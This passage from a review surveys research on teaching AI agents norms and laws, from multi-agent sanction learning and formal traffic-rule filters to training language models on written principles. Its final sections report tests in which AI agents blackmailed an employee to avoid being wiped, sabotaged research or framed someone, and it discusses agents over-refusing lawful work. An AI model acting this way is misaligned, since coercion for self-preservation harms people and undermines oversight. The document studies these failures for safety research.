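Ethics shaping can not only tolerate common bad habits but also penalise an agent for avoiding them. If most drivers exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h, the agent may receive a penalty for driving at the limit. Norms also change, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on older examples of good behaviour may perpetuate norms that society is abandoning.

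These tests can't show how serious such problems are, because Wu and Lin generated the "human" data with random walks that mostly followed ethical rules they chose themselves. In the second world, the simulated drivers put avoiding an injured cat ahead of avoiding a collision, a priority few people would want a driverless car to imitate.

The method also exaggerates majorities. At the confidence level in these tests, each additional recording of an action multiplies its probability relative to the alternative by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If ten people turned left at a corner and seven turned right, the resulting human policy gives turning right a probability of about 1 in 6,900. The agent could then treat turning right as unethical, although 41% of the people did it.

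### Demonstrators who follow different norms

When people disagree, an agent can learn a separate reward function from each of them and then use human feedback to combine these functions. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) do this in two stages in *MORAL*. They first apply inverse reinforcement learning to each demonstrator separately, using neural networks instead of a list of features. Then they train a single agent on a weighted sum of the learned reward functions, and find the weights by showing someone pairs of the agent's runs and asking which is better.

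The probability that this person prefers run $i$ to run $j$ is

$$p(i \succ j \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot r(i)}}{e^{\,w\cdot r(i)} + e^{\,w\cdot r(j)}}$$

where $r(i)$ lists the run's total under each reward function and $w$ contains the weights. Suppose one run scores 3 for helping people and 1 for cleaning, and another scores 1 and 3. Under weights of 0.6 for helping and 0.2 for cleaning, the person prefers the first run with probability 0.69. If the weights are the other way round, the probability is 0.31. A vote for the first run therefore makes the first pair of weights 2.2 times as likely relative to the second. The program picks the pairs of runs whose comparison should tell it most.

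In the Emergency test, six people are lost in a burning room, and the agent's task reward is only for standing at a fire extinguisher. It learned to help from 50 demonstrations, and answers to its questions put rescues first. Peschl and colleagues compared it with an agent that learned its whole reward from preferences:

| Method | People saved (of 6) | Time steps at the extinguisher | Questions asked |
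|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Preferences only | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

The comparison favours MORAL, which also had the task reward and the demonstrations, but the saving in questions is large.

In the Delivery test, the agent has 50 steps in which to deliver parcels, help people and clean dirty tiles. One demonstrator only helped and the other only cleaned, but both avoided stepping on vases. With 25 questions per run, the agent usually came close to the balance of delivering, helping and cleaning that the answers favoured. It broke more vases as the weight on deliveries grew, because the delivery reward includes no penalty for breaking them.

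Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and had the answers favour whichever run broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. The weights can't be negative, so if every learned reward function discourages breaking vases, every combination of them does too. An adviser therefore can't reverse a preference that all the demonstrators share, whether the adviser is malicious or is trying to correct a bad habit.

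Trained agents supplied all the demonstrations, and a program answered all the questions. Real people are less consistent, and when just 10% of the answers were random, the agent's behaviour matched the intended balance much less closely. The method also relies on whoever answers the questions to settle disagreements between demonstrators.

### Learning from punishment

An agent can learn more about norms from seeing an act punished than from never seeing it done, because punishment shows that somebody objects to the act. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied groups of agents that can see every punishment in the group. Nobody tells the agents what the norms are, and at first there are none.

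Each agent can zap others nearby with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards costs it 10 points. Each agent trains a classifier on the public record to predict whether the group would punish what it is looking at. Whenever it zaps someone, it then receives an extra reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if its classifier gives punishment a probability of at least } 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

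In the main tests, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. The agents have a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes, but not to comply themselves. They learn to comply because being zapped lowers their reward.

In one game, 16 agents eat berries of three colours and can replant them. Berries grow faster when one colour dominates, but half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Groups with the classifier settled on a dominant colour more often and earned more in total than groups without it. They punished each other, by zapping, at least as often, so the gain came from directing the punishments better. The classifier also helped in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

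In some runs, the group settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. If agents happen to plant blue and punish others early on, the classifiers learn that pattern and the group enforces it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. An agent that learns from sanctions therefore learns what its group punishes, even if the group is wrong.

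The method also has practical limits. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can recognise free riders only because agents change colour according to their last action. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose early and then fell back, possibly because agents forget how to punish an offence that no longer occurs. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than those with the public record.

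### How a pointless rule can help

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to follow and enforce norms that are fixed in advance. Eight agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the harm.

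When a taboo forbids eating the poisonous berry, the other agents see an agent that eats one change colour. A zapped agent loses 35 points. The zapper normally loses 20, but it gains 15 if its target is marked by the colour change. The offender thus loses almost nine berries' worth of points soon after its mistake, which is much easier to learn from than a slow poisoning. Groups with this taboo earned more than groups without it, even though each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points.

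In a third condition, the researchers added an identical taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" raised the group's earnings further. Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to extra practice at enforcement. Agents can use the same skill to enforce any rule, spotting a marked agent and hitting it with the beam, whereas learning to avoid a particular berry helps with only one rule. With a second taboo to practice on, they punish poison eaters more reliably, and the group learns sooner to avoid the poison.

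The result depends on punishment being a skill that takes practice. The silly rule would burden a society whose members already enforce their rules well, without bringing this benefit. The experiment also doesn't show how agents could discover the norms, because the environment marks every offender.

### A newcomer among strangers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer an unstated norm from the conduct of others. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place where the norm applies to six to ten agents. It has 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own goals. At least one of the other agents always breaks the norm, and a red cross appears over any agent that does.

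The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on manners it picked up in training. They concern where an agent may go, how it may move, how it should queue and who may use which seats or doors. After the learning period, Li and colleagues tested each model in new situations and counted a success only if it completed its task without violating any norm.

| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
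|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Humans (best result for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was working out what the norms were, since it could follow most of them once it had that information. Deep Q-networks trained for a million steps on each norm succeeded at most 13% of the time.

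The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty but revised the hypothesis only when one of its own moves drew a sanction. Yet conduct that goes unpunished in public is strong evidence that the norms allow it, and a newcomer can use that evidence without offending anyone. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

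Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, both to choose permissible actions and to judge the actions of others. The model's success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still hardly ever revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

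## Can a learning agent be taught to obey the law?

Laws are published, so a learning agent doesn't have to infer them from who gets punished, but somebody must still translate the text into rules a program can check. Researchers have done this for a few traffic rules, and agents restricted to verified actions broke none of them. Laws with vague terms are harder to enforce this way, and an agent that obeys only to avoid a fine will break the law whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the fine.

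### From statute to formula

The wording of a law is authoritative, and courts, rather than the agent's designers, have the final say on what it means. Some of that wording is deliberately vague. A duty of "reasonable care", for example, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what a careful person would have done. Exceptions may be in a different statute from the rule they limit, and a legislature can amend either. An agent that works over the internet can be subject to conflicting laws, as when a court in one country orders a company to hand over data that another country's privacy law forbids it to release.

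The German rule on following distance is precise enough for a formula. A driver must stay far enough behind the car ahead to avoid hitting it even if it stops suddenly. If another car cuts in and takes up the gap, the driver has a fixed time to restore it. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, write this in temporal logic, roughly as

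$$G\big(\text{same lane} \land \text{car ahead} \land \neg\,\text{recent cut-in} \rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

The agent's reward is based on the formula's robustness, which measures by how much the car satisfies or breaks the rule. A car one metre short of the safe distance therefore loses less reward than one ten metres short.

Such a formula can use only information in the data. Another German rule limits driving faster than the traffic on the left. Huang and colleagues left out some of its exceptions because their motorway recordings contained no ramps or broad lane markings. They show that their network anticipates violations beyond the planner's two-second horizon, but don't report how often the car complied.

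### Giving way at sea

International regulations for preventing collisions say what two motor vessels must do when their courses cross. The one that has the other on its right must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, express the first duty as

$$G\big(\text{persistent crossing} \rightarrow (F_{[0,130]}\,\text{turn right} \land F_{[60,200]}\,\neg\,\text{collision course})\big)$$

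The subscripts are time limits in seconds. A crossing is persistent if it would last at least 60 seconds with both vessels holding course. The vessel must then turn right by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds, and must be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff chose these numbers because the regulations require only a change of course that others can recognise.

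The formula then restricts the agent as follows:

1. A program classifies the situation. There may be no encounter, a duty to hold course, a duty to give way, or an emergency.
2. If the vessel must give way in a crossing, the program takes the commands that turn it right by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds.
3. It simulates each one, adding further 40-second segments if necessary, and looks for a manoeuvre that ends the collision course without the vessels meeting on the way.
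4. The agent chooses among the commands that begin such a manoeuvre. All others are unavailable.

If the vessel must hold its course, only one command remains. The simulation assumes that the other vessel also follows the rules. In case it doesn't, a separate check computes every position the other vessel could reach within three minutes. If any of them overlaps the agent's course, a fixed emergency controller takes over.

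The regulations require a last-minute manoeuvre that minimises the risk of collision, but they don't define that standard, which leaves it too vague to formalise. Krasowski and Althoff designed three manoeuvres that seemed sensible, and they acknowledge that they can't verify them. They also limited the work to two vessels, because with three the regulations can require a vessel to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another.

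They trained each type of agent ten times and tested it on 600 artificial encounters:

| Agent | Reached its goal | Average duration | Collisions | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule guidance | 86.8% | 566 s | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Penalty in training | 90.7% | 544 s | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Penalty in training, filter added afterwards | 47.6% | 702 s | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty and filter throughout | 86.3% | 647 s | 0 | 0 |

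Complying with the law lowered the last agent's rate of reaching its goal by about four percentage points and made its runs 19% longer than those of the agent with only a penalty. A proof guarantees that it commits no violations, given the assumptions about the other vessel and perfect sensors. It also had no collisions, which was observed rather than proven, but the evidence is strong because the agents with a penalty alone collided in about 170 of 6,000 runs.

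This comparison doesn't fully test penalties against binding limits, because the penalty depended on the other vessel's distance, bearing and speed, not on whether the agent had violated a formula. A penalty for actual violations might have worked better.

The third row shows the same pattern as Pac-Man, where a filter stopped the violations but an agent trained without it then played badly. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the late filter pushed agents into situations they had rarely met in training. Amending a regulation could also put agents in unfamiliar situations. Adding the filter late hurt performance much less in 49 encounters reconstructed from real traffic off the US coast, where it lowered the share of goals reached from 84.7% to 82.4%. But those encounters were easier, and even unfiltered agents rarely collided.

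### Driving by the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, include traffic law in the reward. Their driving model is a small vision-language model that takes a camera image, readings such as the car's speed, and an instruction such as "turn left", and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver on about 20,000 simulated images. It was then trained on three provisions of the UK Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe distance and giving priority to vulnerable road users.

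For the safe distance, a second vision model describes the scene, and a logic program derives factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type. The required distance is

$$SD = BSD \times \max(F_{traffic}, F_{visibility}, F_{road}, F_{vehicle})$$

where BSD is the stopping distance in normal conditions. Taking the maximum is a legal interpretation. If a wet road calls for twice the normal distance and poor visibility for 1.5 times, this formula requires twice the distance, while multiplying the factors would require three times.

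In each situation, the program samples four candidate actions and projects the car's motion a short way ahead. An action's score is its average over the applicable rules, counting 1 for each rule it satisfies and -1 for each it breaks, plus a small bonus for compliance. The program then subtracts the squared difference between the action and what the automated driver did. The training method, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reinforces the candidates that score above the group's average.

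On about 3,600 new images, the share of rule checks the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for individual rules run from −1 (always broken) to 1 (always satisfied):

| Rule | After imitation | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe following distance | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Priority for vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The imitating model broke the same rules as the demonstrations it learned from. On icy roads, it kept to a safe speed in only 43.6% of cases, and it never slowed for pedestrians when the rule required it. Training on the rules fixed both problems but improved following distance only a little, and a score of 0.80 still means a violation in about one case in ten. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the fact that following distance depends on what other vehicles do.

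The perfect score for priority is less impressive than it looks, because the check measures only whether the car begins to slow down. A car that braked too gently to stop for a pedestrian could still pass. The same program also calculated both the rewards and the test results, so any error in how it interpreted the scene or the law would affect both.

It is unclear how much this training interferes with the driving task. After it, the model's actions were closer to the automated driver's, and on straight stretches the model braked about 39% of the time, compared with about 30% for two other versions of the method. But it never drove a whole journey, so the test doesn't show whether it would arrive late or brake so often that it became a hazard.

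### When a fine is a price

When only one Highway Code rule applies, the driving model's reward is 2.05 points higher for obeying it than for breaking it. When three apply, the reward averages over them, so the difference falls to about 0.68 points for each. The model loses 1 point for closing a throttle that the automated driver had fully open. It therefore gains by closing the throttle for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, but may lose by doing so if two other rules also apply. The Highway Code does not weaken the duty to a pedestrian when there is also a car ahead.

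An agent that treats a legal fine as a cost will break the law when it gains more than the expected fine. Suppose crossing a closed park saves a delivery robot's owner €3 per trip, the fine is €50, and the police catch one crossing in 40. The expected fine is €1.25, so the robot crosses. A fine above €120 would stop it, unless it learned to cross when the police were less likely to catch it. If that cut the risk to one in 400, a €120 fine would cost an average of only 30 cents per crossing.

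Some charges are meant to be a price for permission. A driver who pays a congestion charge has done nothing wrong, but paying a fine for running a red light doesn't make it legal to run one.

A penalty during training can still teach an agent to treat a law as binding. Unlike the police, the designer can penalise every violation the program detects, so a robot trained with a large enough penalty stays out of the park even when no one is watching. A filter such as the one at sea doesn't depend on the size of a penalty.

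Legal philosophers describe the same two attitudes in people. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only for its material consequences. H. L. A. Hart contrasted this kind of attitude with the "internal point of view" of someone who accepts rules as a standard for their own conduct. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. An "AI henchman" serves its user loyally and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. It would still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid attention.

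### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to act illegally even when their users tell them to. They compare this with the law on human agents, who have no duty to carry out unlawful instructions. They also point out that states control corporations through more than fines. A corporation can be founded only for lawful purposes, its directors must not knowingly cause it to break the law, and a court can dissolve it if it keeps doing so.

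They worry most about government because sanctions are weakest there. Immunities often protect officials from lawsuits, so much of the deterrence comes from the threat of criminal punishment. An AI agent does not fear punishment, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose the check provided by officials who refuse illegal orders.

Under the proposal, the agent would read statutes and cases in ordinary language, keep up with amendments and consult lawyers when in doubt, whereas in the traffic studies people translated each law into code. The law would treat the agent as a "legal actor", with duties but no rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a legal analogue.

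Many crimes also require knowledge or intent, which an AI agent may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring these from its instructions, its written reasoning or its internal workings. Alternatively, the law could ignore mental states and forbid the harmful act itself, such as making false statements to obtain money.

They favour enforcing the law through liability after a breach in many settings. In the riskiest settings, anyone who wants to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes the same requirement for any agent entrusted with government power.

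### Unjust, uncertain and excessive obedience

An agent that follows the law will follow unjust laws too. If a state makes it a crime to shelter refugees, a law-following booking agent will turn them away. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a company's chosen values lack, and that agents should follow core constitutional, criminal and tort law rather than every statute. The first reply doesn't apply in a dictatorship, and even core criminal law can be unjust. Still, an agent could obey the law and refuse a lawful but cruel order, as long as no law required it to comply.

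Commenting on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, a critic objected that good laws add nothing, because an AI that follows human preferences would comply with them anyway. O'Keefe answered that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. The critic replied that law-following should instead be compared with a better way of encoding what people want. The critic has a point if such a method exists, but until it does, an agent with slightly wrong values would do less damage if it also refused to commit fraud.

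Because legal interpretation is often uncertain, an agent that acts only when it is sure an action is legal will refuse a great deal of ordinary work. But an agent that takes a thousand actions a day, each with a 5% risk of being illegal, can expect to break the law about 50 times a day. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk but leave the amount to further research.

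An agent can also over-comply because it reads a rule without its exceptions. A driverless taxi that refused to speed in a medical emergency might be misapplying the law, since many legal systems recognise necessity as a defence. The remedy is better legal reasoning, so the proposal depends heavily on how well a model can interpret the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions of the proposal among more than forty scholars but do not try to state a consensus.

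### Teaching a language model two European laws

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge whether conduct is legal under the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. They arranged each law as a tree, from chapters down to individual clauses. For every path from top to bottom, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one case that the law prohibits and one that it permits, with parties, facts and arguments. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, half of them for testing.

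Training had two stages. Qwen3-8B, a small model, first learned to imitate DeepSeek's written reasoning about the cases. It then practised with GRPO, making five attempts at each case, with the reward

$$R = R_{format} \times \left(R_{comply} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right)$$

$R_{format}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{comply}$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer in the required layout earns 10/9 if its verdict is correct and 1/9 if it is wrong. Any other answer earns 0. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning cites the right provision.

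Guessing would score about 50% on the test cases:

| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (a safety filter) | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation and GRPO | 66.9% | 77.3% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 27 correct verdicts out of 842 for the AI Act and only 8 out of 506 for the GDPR, which could be chance.

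Oddly, DeepSeek misjudged about two in five of the cases it wrote. Either the cases are very hard or their facts don't reliably settle the verdict. Three doctoral students rated 50 cases from each law and scored them above 95% for fitting the law, but they didn't have to reach their own verdicts. The trained model may therefore have learned partly how DeepSeek writes a prohibited case. Testing the model on cases written by lawyers would check this.

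The GDPR test also gives little weight to the rules that matter most to a company handling data. Judging by the accuracy figures, only 137 of its 506 cases come from the chapters on principles, people's rights, the duties of those who process data, and transfers abroad. Another 162 come from the chapters on supervisory authorities and how they cooperate. Training raised accuracy on the 137 central cases from 69% to 84%, a better result than the overall score suggests.

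The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The task also tests only part of what an agent needs to follow the law. The models judged complete descriptions of other people's conduct, and they had no goal of their own that a verdict of "prohibited" would have kept them from reaching.

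## Does norm guidance work for language models?

A language model may judge a legal case correctly and still act badly when it has a goal to protect, so norm training has to change its behavior as well as its knowledge. Developers have made progress with training material in ordinary language, which in one set of tests cut blackmail and similar misconduct from about one run in five to about one in a hundred. But they can't yet predict how far the improvement extends beyond the situations they have tested, and none of their methods offers the kind of proof of compliance that a logical filter can.

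### Turning written principles into rewards

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or part of a word, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Another language model, rather than a theorem prover, grades the answer against the norm.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which takes its name from a short list of written principles. Their model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests in light of the principles, and learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Then came reinforcement learning. Suppose a shop forgot to send a parcel, and its manager asks the model for a message that blames the weather. The training loop runs as follows:

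1. The model writes two answers. Answer A contains the false excuse, and answer B offers an honest apology.
2. A program draws one principle at random, such as "choose the more honest answer", and asks a second language model which answer fits it better.
3. The second model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. These become the label for the pair.
4. A preference model, which gives every answer a score $r$, learns from many such labels. It adjusts its scores until $\sigma(r_B - r_A)$ is close to 0.9, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Here B has to score about 2.2 points more than A.
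5. The original model writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, the reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

$$R = r(\text{answer}) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}$$

where $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could wander into strange text that happens to score well.

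People still judged which answers were helpful, but no one had to label answers as harmful or harmless. However, the method does not rank norms. The program draws the principles at random, so when two conflict, the result is an average of the grader's verdicts.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a restraining bolt. Its designers break a policy on refusals into simple statements about an answer, such as "refuses the request" or "is judgemental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

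$$R = R_{helpful} + \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

A program fits the weights $w_i$ to a small set of example answers so that the ideal answer to each request gets the highest total. This resembles the linear program that computes penalties for an ordered restraining bolt, but it relies on examples instead of a proof. On a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

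Both methods give the model a score but not the text of the rule. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, trains the model on the policy itself. The researchers put the relevant policy in the prompt and had a model reason about it before answering. They kept the examples that a grader approved, deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the rest, so that it learned to recall the policy and reason from it. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the grader was given the policy and the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to write deceptive reasoning. The trained models resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

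Developers still use graders and written policies, but they designed these methods mainly for a model that answers one question at a time. Newer methods also train the model on documents that explain the principles and on a wider variety of practice situations, including ones where it has tools.

### Moral rewards in repeated games

A grader can misread a principle. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, avoid that risk by writing the moral reward as a formula. They fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 2 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. Their rewards for a single move were:

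| Type of agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Deontological | $-\xi$ for defecting after the other player has cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the other player's payoff |
| Selfish and deontological | Own payoff, minus $\xi$ for defecting after the other player has cooperated |

Suppose both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting then gains a player 1 point whatever the other does, so a selfish agent that considers only the current move defects. A penalty $\xi$ above 1 makes cooperating the better move when the other player has just cooperated. The utilitarian reward makes it the better move in every case, because cooperating always raises the joint total by 2 points.

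The purely deontological reward forbids betrayal, but it gives two agents that keep defecting no reason to start cooperating. The reward is 0 for either choice after the other player has defected, so both agents can defect forever without breaking the norm.

The fine-tuned models learned to act on their moral rewards, and a model that had first learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it. Some of the strategies also appeared in other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) doubts that this shows general moral learning, because the training was long and the new games resembled the training game. That doubt seems only partly right to me, because some of the reward formulas should transfer better than others.

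The deontological rule refers only to the players' moves, so it applies unchanged to any game with the same two moves, whereas a utilitarian agent has to take the new payoffs into account. An agent that has only learned a habit of cooperating will look like a utilitarian until it plays a game in which both players do best by defecting.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses imitation instead of rewards. It computes the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one in a version of the game where the players move in turn, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices. Like the reward formulas, this method requires someone to write the morality down as a function of payoffs, which is possible in few situations outside a game.

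Without such training, models behave unevenly in these games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated games with a strong moral context, where moral behaviour could threaten an agent's earnings or survival. GPT-4o-mini behaved most morally, and Qwen-3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 least. None of them behaved morally throughout, and the models lapsed most often in the prisoner's dilemma and against opponents who behaved badly. These models are old, but agents doing real work still face the same conflict between morality and self-interest.

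### Teaching Claude why

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reading a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the employee. A typical model reasoned that blackmail was an ethical grey area, but that being wiped would stop it from pursuing the goal it had been given.

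*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

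The researchers experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training predated the published tests. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

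They then generated new answers using extra instructions to think carefully, act openly, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the answers.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
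| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 0–1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the cleanest evidence that reasons matter. Both sets used the same kind of dilemma, and the model avoided the misconduct in both, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its values openly. This reasoning appeared in the model's explanation to its user, because the researchers had switched off its private reasoning.

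The advice in the last row differs much more from the tests, because a person faces the dilemma and Claude only talks to them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

To produce these conversations, Claude drafted a problem based on one part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and then revised the draft. It wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution, reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant passage, and rewrote the answer to fit the passage better. Without the final rewrite, misconduct was still 19%, hardly below the starting point. The advice format therefore does little by itself, and most of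 the benefit comes from the quality of the answers.

### Why practising the test carried over less well

Training on dilemmas like the tests lowered the test scores but did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit of a broader range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, using about 1/28 as much text as the larger set of dilemmas contained. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can be worse than useless as a safety measure, because the problem remains but the test no longer detects it.

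The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

A likely explanation is that a model can fit a narrow set of examples by learning a narrow lesson. Every transcript about blackmail fits both "don't use the affair against Kyle" and "don't coerce people to protect yourself", but only the second rule helps in a new situation. Training on answers that explain the choice rules out some of the narrower lessons, and training on advice about copyright, power grids and office politics rules out more of them.

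### Documents and stories about good conduct

Before training the model to hold conversations, the researchers also tried changing how it predicted AIs would behave. They trained a base model, which has learned only to continue text, on imitation blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier learned labels from its stories, but this model learns from the narration itself, which can include a character's reasons for acting.

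With a large collection of both, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the models had much less safety training than a finished Claude. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Many were also meant to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that theme matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would be enough.

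Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from question-and-answer conversations with the same information. Models that recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, though reciting it is different from following it. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed a sign of incomplete learning, answering differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

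The benefits survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers also made ordinary safety exercises more varied by adding more complicated instructions and a list of tools. This made misconduct in the tests fall faster, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. The researchers don't claim that any of this would stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward.

### Does alignment training generalise?

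Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The failed training on test-like dilemmas is an example of what Lindsey describes. The success of the advice data is harder to reconcile with Lindsey's judgement, but that judgement is about what usually happens, and *Teaching Claude Why* reports the best results from the many variants the researchers tried. The evidence for that success also comes from a few tests of older models.

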